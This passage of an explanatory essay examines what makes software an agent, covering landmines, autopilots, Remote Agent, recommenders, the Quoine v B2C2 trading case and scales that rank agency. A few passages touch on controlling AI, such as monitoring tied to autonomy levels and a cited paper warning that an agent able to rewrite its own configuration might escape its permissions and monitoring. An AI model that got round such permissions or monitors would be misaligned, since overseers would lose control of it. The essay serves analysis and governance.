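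### Is a landmine an autonomous weapon?

Definitions of autonomous weapons also focus on what people no longer have to do. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

A soldier buries and arms an anti-tank mine that explodes under a weight of more than 150 kilograms, then leaves. The mine doesn't explode when someone walks over it, but it does a week later when a truck drives over it. The mine certainly engaged the truck, and it did so without further intervention, since nobody approved the explosion. It is less clear whether the mine selected the truck. It did, by weight, if selecting means responding to some things and not others, but not if selecting means identifying a target or comparing several.

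The Department of Defense explicitly exempts mines from its policy. This is sensible, particularly as other rules cover mines, but it suggests that the rest of the policy's wording doesn't exclude them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has accepted that mines can be considered rudimentary autonomous weapons.

A mine isn't an agent on either test. It destroys itself when it acts, so its action can't affect its later input. A heat-seeking missile fired at an aircraft passes the feedback test, because each turn it makes changes where the target appears in its sensor, which guides the next turn. But the missile isn't autonomous under the definition, because the pilot who fired it selected the target.

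In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction outside warfare. They describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only what they are supposed to make. That reason wouldn't rule out agency in a mine, which may kill a farmer long after the war is over. They also hold that a system has more agency if people can give it a goal without specifying how to reach it. This criterion works better for mines, because a mine's makers specify everything it will do.

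### The verdicts

| System | Feedback test | Adaptation test, system alone | Adaptation test, with its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude-holding autopilot | passes | fails | passes through its engineers |
| MCAS, working sensor | passes | fails | passes through its engineers |
| MCAS, faulty sensor | fails on the stricter reading | fails | passes through its engineers |
| Remote Agent | passes | passes for faults that its model covers | passes |
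| Perseverance's navigation | passes | fails | passes through its planners and engineers |
| Language model planning a single drive | fails | untested | passes through retraining |
| Google's cooling system | passes | fails between rounds of training | passes through retraining |
| Driverless car | passes | mostly fails | passes through retraining |
| Landmine | fails | fails | passes through its designers |

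Perseverance has faced something close to the adaptation test on Mars. In autumn 2024 it began to climb a hill that turned out to be much looser than it looked. Turning the wheels now had a different effect, because they slipped instead of moving the rover forward. The software measured the slipping, but once this passed a limit, it could only stop the rover. The human planners did the adapting. They noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, sent the rover that way, and had it drive backwards and across the slope. They also raised the limits so that it could keep steering itself. Maimone and colleagues report that it eventually reached the top.

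The cooling system would adapt on its own, but only after a delay. If a technician installed a pump that used more energy at high speed than the old one, the networks would keep making predictions for the old pump until they had trained on enough new data. Driverless cars have a similar weakness. They can respond to an icy road because their developers prepared for ice. But if drivers in some city learned that the cars always give way and began to cut in front of them, the cars would keep giving way until the company gave them a new policy.

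Remote Agent is harder to judge. When the command to turn off the camera stopped working, the software inferred that the switch had failed and made a different plan without help from its engineers. It passed the adaptation test if we call the plan its policy, but not if we call the whole planning procedure its policy, because that procedure never changed. Abel and colleagues would regard this as a choice of frame, as with the thermostat that has an extra rule for reversing its switch.

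There is good reason to prefer the first description here. The thermostat's designer has to anticipate the reversal and specify the response. Remote Agent's engineers described the spacecraft's parts and how they could fail, and left the software to work out what each failure meant for the plan. It could therefore plan for combinations of faults and goals that nobody had listed, but it still depended on the engineers' description of the parts. If a thruster had started pushing in the wrong direction and the model didn't include that possibility, Livingstone could not have identified the fault, and the planner would have kept scheduling turns as if the thruster worked.

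## Whose goals does the software pursue, and who answers for it?

Remote Agent made its own plans, but its goals came from people at NASA. The goals in the other families came from people too, whether engineers, a worm's author or a pilot. Some philosophers conclude that such software isn't an agent in its own right, and that people remain answerable for what it does.

### Goals that come from people

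Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues for a moderate version of this view in four steps:

1. Software can be autonomous in a weak sense, by running without human intervention, or in a stronger sense, by pursuing a goal under changing conditions. Only software that is autonomous in the stronger sense is a candidate for agency.
2. The goal comes from people. The software may set itself sub-goals, but these serve a purpose that its designers chose. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, come from its biology.
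3. The software can still have "minimal agency". This requires only that it is distinct from its environment and does something there by itself, according to a goal or norm. But the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the software.
4. To judge what the software did, we therefore have to ask what people wanted from it and which other values it should have respected. The answers lead back to people, who bear the responsibility.

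Popa's main example is an app that monitors a user's mental health. When the app is unsure, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. How the software works can't fully explain this, but it makes sense if the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the app fails a patient, its designers may be responsible, and possibly also the medical staff who thought it suitable for that patient.

Popa is replying to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their behavior depends partly on what happens to them after they leave their developers, who can't check or control each step. If nobody had enough control, it seems unfair to blame anyone. In one of Matthias's examples, a toy robot learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. Popa answers that the designers meant the robot to entertain the child, that toys should also be safe,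 and that the designers should have planned and tested for safety.

This shows that somebody had a duty, even if nobody foresaw the collision. It doesn't settle how much blame the designers deserve if they tested the robot carefully and the accident was hard to predict. Popa agrees with Matthias that it is wrong to blame people for what they couldn't fully control, and would rather spread responsibility across designers and the institutions that approve their products.

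The second step is the most open to challenge. Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's goals to be built in by someone else. People also take on goals from others. We would still say that a salesperson acts when working towards a target that a manager set. Popa could answer that the salesperson has other goals, such as earning a living, and can resign. That does distinguish the salesperson from an autopilot, but a bacterium can't give up the goal of surviving either. If a bacterium has goals of its own and a thermostat doesn't, the difference seems to be that the bacterium's goal came from natural selection and the thermostat's came from a designer. This matters for blame, since we can question a designer but not natural selection, but it is less clear why it should matter for whether something acts.

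Software may also seem to pursue a different goal from the one people chose for it. For example, Arghal and colleagues' language model sometimes picked up a useless key. On Popa's account, this was a failure because it didn't serve the goal people had given the model. But watching the model would be a better way to predict what it would do next than asking what its designers wanted.

### How much do designers control?

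Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio make the stronger claim, in a 2017 paper that Chan and colleagues quote, that what computational artefacts do is "in the control of the humans that design them". This is nearly true of a program that sells 250 contracts a minute, but only partly true of a recommender. A recommender's designers decide what to reward and whether to keep it running, but they can't predict which of millions of videos it will show to whom.

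Chan and colleagues say they chose the word "agency" to counter the idea that developers fully control their systems. They worry that if we decide in advance that software can't have agency, we won't recognize when we are giving up our own to it. They also insist that calling software an agent doesn't reduce people's moral responsibility. They compare this responsibility to an employer's liability for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

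The comparison with an employee shows that one party can act while another answers for it. The comparison is imperfect because an injured person can usually blame the employee as well as the employer, whereas software can't pay compensation or feel ashamed. If anything, this is a reason to be stricter with the company behind the software.

The worry about lost control fits the earlier cases less well. People lost control of Knight Capital's router and of MCAS, though neither had much agency. Someone who treated agency as the warning sign would have overlooked both, so it seems safer to ask directly whether people can predict the software, check it and stop it. The concept of agency is more useful for the cases Chan and colleagues mainly have in mind, which don't depend on a bug. A recommender that learned to polarize its users would be doing what its training rewarded, so engineers looking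 for faulty code would find none.

### Does an agent need a mind?

Requiring mental states, as the philosopher Danielle Swanepoel does, is a more direct way to exclude software. In the standard theory behind this kind of view, as Popa describes it, going to the cupboard for coffee counts as an action because it is caused by a desire for coffee and a belief that there is some in the cupboard. If a worm or an autopilot has no desires or beliefs, nothing it does is an action, however well it copes with its surroundings.

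This would give the same verdict on all five families, and it matches what many people mean when they say that a thermostat doesn't really want anything. But as Popa points out, it might also exclude many animals, if they can't represent their goals. Followers of Dennett avoid this problem by asking only whether the intentional stance helps us predict the system.

Luciano Floridi thinks something can be an agent without having a mind. According to van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Floridi holds that language models have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to be intelligent or to understand. If Floridi is right about what acting requires, this separation happened much earlier, since a thermostat keeps a room warm without understanding anything.

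One of van Lier's objections is that a chatbot doesn't produce meaningful text by itself. A person has to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and correct it, so the text comes from a partnership with an intelligent human. The idea of such a partnership comes from Sven Nyholm's 2018 discussion of automated cars and weapons. Nyholm thinks these machines can have significant agency, but usually as junior partners supervised by people. This description fits a Waymo car that requests help from remote staff reasonably well. It doesn't fit Slammer, which had no supervisor, and it fits a language model less well once the model runs in a loop and checks its own results.

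Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is far too broad. In a paper with Jeff Sanders, Floridi started from the idea that an agent is anything that changes its environment, and accepted that by this standard a person is no different from an earthquake. But Popa reports that the same paper goes on to describe agents as interactive, autonomous and able to learn from earlier interactions. This description excludes earthquakes and thermostats, because neither can learn.

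Van Lier would reserve the word for things that have some say in what they do, so that an action can be "up to" them. She applies this to self-driving laboratories, in which software generates hypotheses and a robot runs experiments to test them. These laboratories seem autonomous compared with older laboratory machines, but compared with a scientist they follow a largely fixed method within the limits of one robot, which could equally be called high-level automation. She leaves open whether they qualify.

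### Facts, words and blame

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same facts. Popa could agree with Franklin and Graesser, for example, that engineers chose the reward for YouTube's recommender, that training produced its policy, and that nobody selected each video by hand. They would still disagree about whether watch time is the recommender's own goal. No experiment could settle this, because Popa uses "own" to describe where a goal came from, while Franklin and Graesser use it to describe what the system works towards.

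Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about control is partly factual. We could ask YouTube's engineers to predict what the system will recommend next month, then count how often they are right. We could also measure how quickly they can stop it. Whether a system has beliefs or desires may also be a factual question, but people can't settle it by testing if they disagree about what would count as evidence.

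Who should pay for the damage is a moral and legal question. Courts have to answer it without waiting for philosophers to agree about agency, and a dispute in Singapore suggests that they can.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades that programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market maker, using a program that placed orders based on prices on other exchanges. B2C2, another market maker, had a program that usually set its prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to calculate from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

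The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its pricing program. The program could no longer read other exchanges' prices, so it stopped placing new orders for ether. Someone had disabled the alert that should have warned the staff.
2. Other traders gradually used up the existing orders.
3. By 19 April, so few orders were left that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine appeared unable to repay it. The exchange automatically began to buy ether for them at the best price on offer.
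4. B2C2's program, also short of orders to read, fell back on its price of 10 bitcoin. This became the best price on offer, and the exchange accepted it.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

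Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But the programs had made these contracts around midnight, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them until morning. If only a trader's knowledge at the moment of the trade mattered, anyone who traded through a program could escape the rule.

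Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew. They reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the explanation for its offer lay in what Boonen was thinking when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They would also have counted anything he learned before the trades, because otherwise a trader could notice a fault and leave the program running.

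The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Boonen had started with a much higher figure, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He thought such trades unlikely and didn't know that Quoine's program had failed. The majority accepted these findings, so the defence failed. It also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

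Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any human would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. When B2C2 discovered the trades at 6.15 the next morning, it sent Quoine a message about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades happened. The majority had rejected a similar test as artificial, because the traders had agreed to deal through programs and hadn't reserved a right to review the results. Mance also held that it can be unconscionable to insist on keeping the benefit of a mistake after discovering it.

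The court held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades, and that B2C2 had a contractual right to the proceeds. It rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. Neither ruling required the judges to decide what the program itself knew or wanted. The majority examined a real programmer's state of mind, and Mance imagined a person who could see what was happening. B2C2's program arguably passes the feedback test, since its trades change the list of orders it reads next, but the case did not depend on this.

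The majority's approach works best when a person chose the number that caused the dispute. The majority limited it to deterministic programs, but a program can be deterministic without anyone having written its rules. A learned pricing policy that is frozen and uses no randomness always gives the same output for the same input. If one of Calvano and colleagues' algorithms had set the price at 10 bitcoin, the court would have learned very little from its programmer's thoughts about learning rates. Mance's question could still have been answered, but relying on it would make it harder for traders to know which of their overnight trades were final.

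### A rule for whoever uses the program

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers a simpler starting point in its model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, which lets the parties agree in advance how to attribute a program's actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for businesses that use such programs. Without an agreement between the parties, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the program for that purpose, even if the program is non-deterministic or the outcome was unexpected.

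Under another article, if a user couldn't reasonably have expected what the program did, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party can't rely on the action. In the Quoine case, the buyers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The parties would then have argued about whether B2C2 should have known this, and the article doesn't specify when it would have had to know. The judges might well have divided again. A model law also has no force until a state enacts it.

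According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that a program has an independent will. An Ohio statute, which the legal website Trellis reproduces, calls contracting programs "electronic agents". Despite this difference in wording, both laws let programs form a contract that nobody has reviewed. A legislature can apparently call a program an agent without treating it as a person.

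### Who gains from the word "agent"?

In *Agents without Agency*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to someone or something, not a property that a system has. People give it that status when they hold it to account, for instance by praising it, blaming it or expecting it to explain itself. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of "agent" from the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's, and found that only one allowed for any kind of accountability.

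They also argue that companies have an incentive to encourage people to see AI models as agents, because some of the blame for what a model does may then shift from the company to the model. They warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability because the law has made their products legal persons. This differs from Gartner's complaint about the "agent washing" of old products.

The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that the tactic works. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite an experiment suggesting that when a robot harms someone, people tend to look for another human to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional robots in which people mostly blamed the developers. Companies can also have the opposite incentive, because a company that calls its product a mere tool can say that the customer who used it is responsible. Under UNCITRAL's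 rule, the customer would often have to answer for a contract.

The claim that agency is only a status seems too strong. Timaite and Castelle object that other definitions risk excluding children, but a toddler who pulls a cat's tail has plainly done something, even though nobody expects the toddler to answer for it. They also cite California, which has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars, as an example of society licensing a machine to act. Such permission depends on what people decide, but a car whose company loses its permit still brakes for pedestrians on a test track as it did the day before.

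## Can old and new systems be ranked by degree of agency?

A thermostat and Remote Agent both pass the feedback test, but a thermostat only switches a heater on and off, while Remote Agent replanned a spacecraft's activities when its camera failed to switch off. Calling both of them agents leaves out most of this difference, so many researchers ask how much of an agent a system is instead of whether it is one.

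*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the idea of degrees of agency to 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one that adds human-like properties such as belief and obligation. They also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to be more precise. People use "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that adapt over time, and each kind needs a different evaluation.

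### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
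- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on each other over time, or how far ahead it predicts.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the review. WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, could to some extent do the searching itself when given only the topic. A person using WebGPT therefore specifies less of the task and steps in less often.

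Chan and colleagues apply the same description to systems that don't use language models. Their examples of increasingly agentic systems include Google's cooling system, Amazon's supply-chain software and the recommenders at Meta, YouTube and Spotify. They also include AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly called a language model to carry out a task on someone's computer. On this view, software didn't become agentic on any particular date. They expected competition to make software more agentic, because a more agentic system needs fewer people to make decisions and write instructions.

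Their remark that many factory robots are autonomous but "do not have agency" fits badly with this approach. They say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, which is one of the four characteristics, so a highly autonomous robot should have at least a little agency. The reason they give, confinement to the factory, isn't one of the four, and it would also exclude Google's cooling system, which is confined to its building. Underspecification explains the difference better, since engineers typically program a factory robot's movements, while the cooling system works out its own settings.

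### Four scales

Chan and colleagues don't say how to measure these characteristics. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call the four scores a system's agentic profile. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels used for driverless cars.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
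|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as a person dictates | no goal | can't do any task |
| 1 | does one automated task | pursues one goal fairly directly | one task |
| 2 | does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | pursues one goal through a longer sequence of actions | closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | does most tasks, with human input on critical points | breaks a goal into subgoals | several different domains |
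| 4 | does all tasks in certain circumstances | balances and orders many subgoals | most domains of human thought |
| 5 | does all tasks without oversight | also generates its own goals | all domains of human thought |

Efficacy (E) depends on how much the system can change its environment (a little, substantially or almost completely) and whether that environment is simulated, "mediated" (the system affects the real world only through people) or physical. A system that only observes gets E.0, and one that can make small changes in a simulation gets E.1. The score rises by one for each step up in impact and by one for each step from simulated to mediated to physical, so near-complete control of a physical environment gets E.5.

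Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves unaided, but people start and end its games, and it can affect only the board. ChatGPT-3.5 could help with many kinds of task, but only through the people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a browser and other software. The Waymo car drives on real streets, where it often can't undo its actions. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and avoiding obstacles.

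### When neither system ranks higher

Under the cautious rule in Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

By this rule, Waymo and Claude with tools both rank above AlphaGo, and Claude with tools ranks above ChatGPT-3.5. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For example, Waymo scores higher than Claude with tools on autonomy and efficacy and the same on goal complexity, but lower on generality because it can only drive.

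To rank Waymo against Claude, someone has to decide how much generality is worth. Suppose we add up the scores, giving generality a weight of w and each of the other scales a weight of 1:

Waymo: 4 + 4 + 4 + 2w = 12 + 2w

Claude: 3 + 3 + 4 + 3w = 10 + 3w

Waymo is ahead if w is less than 2, and Claude is ahead if it is more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't propose weights or add up the scores, and there is good reason not to, because the levels give only an order and don't show how far apart they are. A total assumes that every step is the same size, so that going from A.3 to A.4 counts as much as going from G.2 to G.3.

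These ratings are also historical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 newer products that do professional and personal tasks with limited human involvement. An agent from 2026 that can finish a long software project with little supervision would plausibly get A.4 for that kind of work, and perhaps G.4 for the range of other things it can do. It would then match the Waymo car on autonomy, match or exceed it on goal complexity, and clearly exceed it on generality. The car could be ahead only on efficacy. If the agent controlled enough of a company's systems to get E.4, it would rank above the car by Dung's rule, without any need to weight the dimensions.

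### Scoring four older systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't rate RPA bots, recommenders, execution algorithms or worms. The scores below are our own illustration of how their scales might apply.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPA bot that polls an invoice queue | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 | G.1 | Does one task, changes a few kinds of record, follows steps that its developer worked out |
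| Recommender that learned to maximize long-run engagement | A.3 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.1 | Picks from millions of items unaided, can change what people see and follow, pursues one goal over many choices |
| The 9% selling program of 2010 | A.1 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 | Carries out one order by one rule, but sells enough to affect a large market |
| Slammer | A.5 | E.3 | GC.0 | G.1 | Had no operator after its release, disrupted networks, pursued no goal of its own |

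By Dung's rule, these scores rank Waymo and Claude 3.5 with tools above the recommender, the recommender above the selling program, and the selling program above the bot. ChatGPT-3.5 came out twelve years after the selling program and was far more versatile, but it doesn't rank higher. It could only give people text, while the selling program traded directly in a market.

Slammer can't be placed in the order because it has the highest autonomy of all eight systems and the lowest goal complexity. It scores A.5, above Waymo's A.4, because the top of the scale requires only that a system do all its tasks without oversight or control. A very simple program can meet that requirement if nobody can recall it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something without a goal isn't an agent, so a high autonomy score wouldn't make Slammer one.

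To score efficacy, we assumed that the older programs acted in mediated environments. The selling program didn't clearly fit any of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's categories, because it sent its orders without a person in between, didn't act in a simulation and didn't handle physical objects. We followed their treatment of Claude, whose environment they describe as primarily mediated even though it could operate software directly. If we instead treated markets and networks as physical environments, because effects there are also hard to undo, the selling program and Slammer would both get E.4, the same as Waymo.

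Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that researchers could measure efficacy more exactly by using empowerment, which is how far a system's actions can influence what it senses later, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to a numerical version of the feedback test. The Slammer worm disabled cash machines, but it sensed nothing that depended on its actions, so its empowerment would be 0, the same as for a system that only observes. A regulator who relied on this measure would therefore class Slammer as having no effect on its environment.

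### Would two people give the same scores?

The bot's autonomy score is the hardest of these to settle. The bot can act only as its developer dictates, which suggests A.0. It automates a single task, which suggests A.1. It also handles every invoice that meets its rules and leaves the rest to a person, which is close to the definition of A.4. A rater who chose A.4 would put the bot level with Waymo on autonomy, and the bot would no longer rank below the recommender or Claude 3.5.

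*Active Inference* (2026) objects to such levels because autonomy has several dimensions. The bot, for example, runs with little supervision but has almost no freedom to choose what it does.

Some of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores are debatable too. They say ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks, but they give it GC.3, the level for systems that can break a complex goal into subgoals.

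Raters who use different frameworks can disagree even more. Dung holds that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and that a language model without tools lacks minimal efficacy, because people have to act on its text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. They could all agree about how the chatbot works and still rate it differently, because the terms mean different things in the two frameworks. Dung requires an autonomous system to start its own activity, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask how much it can do without external direction.

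There is little evidence on how often raters agree. In Staufer and colleagues' index, seven authors recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 products, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries, just under 3%. This suggests that the index is reliable, but it doesn't test the scales. Many of the entries were facts such as prices and release dates, and a reviewer who can see the first answer may be inclined to accept it. In a better test, several people would separately score the same mixture of old and new systems, using the same documents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating measures for their scales is still a significant task.

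### Which dimensions should count?

Waymo and Claude 3.5 can't be ranked against each other when generality is one of the scales, but without it Waymo ranks above Claude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that some of the definitions of an agent they surveyed don't mention generality, and neither Chan and colleagues nor Dung includes it.

Dung's dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung takes to involve having beliefs and being able to reflect on and revise those reasons. A language model might score higher than a driverless car on this dimension, so including it could again mean that neither ranks above the other.

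Other researchers choose different dimensions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three, including goal persistence, which means keeping the same goal but changing strategy when an approach fails. Scripted bots would score low on goal persistence. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses eight dimensions, and describes recommenders and GPS navigation as somewhat goal-directed but with no drive to preserve themselves. Crook's profile of a recommender uses a different set of eight.

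*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) lists the attributes of agentic AI that appear in 21 papers. Goal complexity appears in 16, autonomy in 15 and learning in 13. Only Bent's paper includes temporal coherence, a system's ability to use memory to act consistently over time. Raji and Bashir had excluded 552 papers about autonomous devices such as cars and drones, so their list is a poor guide to which attributes matter for older systems.

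Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales don't include learning. A recommender that retrains every night and one whose owners stopped training it years ago could get the same scores, even though only the first would adapt if its recommendations began to affect users differently. Their profile therefore can't replace the adaptation test.

Dung defends his dimensions as useful for comparing people, animals and software, and leaves open whether they also capture what agency really is. This standard is sensible, but it makes the right list of dimensions depend on the question. There is good reason to give generality a lot of weight when studying which jobs software could replace, but little reason to include it when investigating a market crash.

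Separate scores can be useful even if they never produce a ranking. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that vary an AI system's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same, which would be impossible with a single score for agency.

### Different scores for the same software

A system's profile can change without any change to its underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that tools can greatly increase what a model can affect, and that memory can let it carry out longer plans. Sometimes adding a few words to the prompt is enough, as in research cited by Chan and colleagues where "let's think step-by-step" made language models much better at sequential reasoning.

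Engin and Hand (2025) note in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that one model may summarize articles for some users and support clinical decisions for others. A single category would therefore be wrong for at least one of these uses. The same is true of older software. If a trader had to approve each of the selling program's orders, the program would be less autonomous, even though its selling rule would be the same.

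One way to rank systems is by what they could do, regardless of what their owners allow. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates a system's capability from its permissions and its behaviour. For example, an agent may be able to rewrite its own configuration but have permission only for routine work. The paper classifies agents by capability because permissions and monitoring might fail to restrain a capable agent.

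This makes sense for planning against the worst case, but it wouldn't distinguish a language model that drafts replies for a person to check from the same model sending them by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to reassess each deployment regularly. Their approach is better for comparing systems in use, but "Claude" or "an RPA bot" has no score until someone describes how people are using it.

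### Drawing a line

Even if every system has some degree of agency, it doesn't follow that every system, including Russell and Norvig's calculator, is an agent. A system can have too little agency to count as an agent, just as everyone has a height but not everyone is tall.

Several of these proposals also set a minimum for agency. Dung requires a system to have states that it seeks out in many situations and maintains when something disturbs them. A chess engine qualifies, but a pocket calculator doesn't. A thermostat would probably qualify, since it restores the room's temperature after someone opens a window.

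Bent sets a higher minimum, requiring an agent to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue its goals by planning over several steps, and keep track of its situation between interactions. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, since it stores a map and returns to its charger when the battery is low. A thermostat fails because it doesn't plan, and the 9% selling program apparently fails too. Recommenders are a borderline case, because some keep a record of each user and pursue a clear goal while others only match patterns. Bent also says that an agent's goals should adapt to its environment rather than stay fixed. Taken literally, this would exclude AlphaGo, whose goal is always to win.

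Staufer and colleagues needed a cut-off to decide which products to include in their index. They required an autonomy level of at least A.3. A product also had to make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a high-level goal, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and adapt to new tasks. These and other requirements, such as public availability, reduced 95 candidates to 30.

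An RPA bot may make dozens of tool calls and have write access, but its developer has chosen the tools and specified every step. A Waymo car doesn't meet the cut-off for inclusion because it only drives. That cut-off suits an index of general-purpose products, but we can't judge a driverless car's autonomy or its effect on the world from its absence there.

Governments face the same problem when they write rules for agents. According to Raji and Bashir, Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It says that agents usually have "some degree" of independent planning and action over several steps, which doesn't tell a company how much its system needs to count as an agent.

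A cut-off on the total score would be precise, but it could exclude dangerous systems. With equal weights, ChatGPT-3.5 gets 10 points and the 9% selling program gets 6. A rule that applied to systems with at least 8 points would cover a chatbot that could only answer questions, but not a program that sold billions of dollars' worth of contracts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead suggest matching particular safeguards to particular scales. A system at autonomy level A.1 might need only periodic review, while one at A.4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy would help determine how strict the safety requirements are. A regulator could then place strict limits on the selling program because of its effect on the market, however simple its goal was, without first deciding whether it was an agent.

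## Do language-model agents differ in kind from earlier software?

An agentic profile can show that a language-model agent scores higher than an RPA bot on several scales, but not whether they are different kinds of system, because a gradual change can end in a difference of kind, as when heated water turns to steam. Some researchers think language-model agents are the software agents of the 1990s with a better component inside (the continuity view). Others think the resemblance is misleading (the break view).

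### A new part in an old design

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues for continuity. He starts from a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, on which an intelligent agent is a computer system that acts flexibly and autonomously in an environment to meet its design objectives. Researchers of that period gave such agents four properties:

- Autonomy: the agent acts without a person directing each step.
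- Reactivity: it responds promptly to changes around it.
- Proactivity: it takes the initiative in pursuing its goals.
- Social ability: it cooperates, competes or bargains with people and other agents.

Botti draws an agent as a loop in which perceptions enter a box marked with a question mark and actions come out. The box stands for whatever technique chooses the actions. In a thermostat, one of his examples, the technique is to compare the temperature with the setting. In other agents it could be a set of rules, a planner or a language model. A company that builds "agentic AI" has therefore changed the technique and kept the rest of the design.

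In the Spanish-language chapter *Agentic AI y Multiagentic*, Botti (2026) develops this into an argument for the "conceptual invariance" of the agent paradigm. Botti separates three levels: the properties that make something an agent (conceptual), its internal organization (architectural), and the techniques that carry out its functions (technological). Botti holds that language models mainly change the technological level, so the concept of an agent stays the same.

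Botti's argument succeeds largely because its definition of an agent is so broad. If any mechanism can choose an agent's actions, from a thermostat's switch to a human brain, then no new mechanism could produce a new kind of agent. Franklin and Graesser also defined a very broad class, but they expected other researchers to divide it into narrower ones. Botti shows that language-model agents belong to the broad class, though they could still be a new kind within it.

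Many older agents chose from a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code to carry them out. Botti calls this a "leap in capability" and thinks the excitement about it is justified. But he complains that people who believe the whole idea of agents is new will ignore decades of research on coordination, trust and communication between them.

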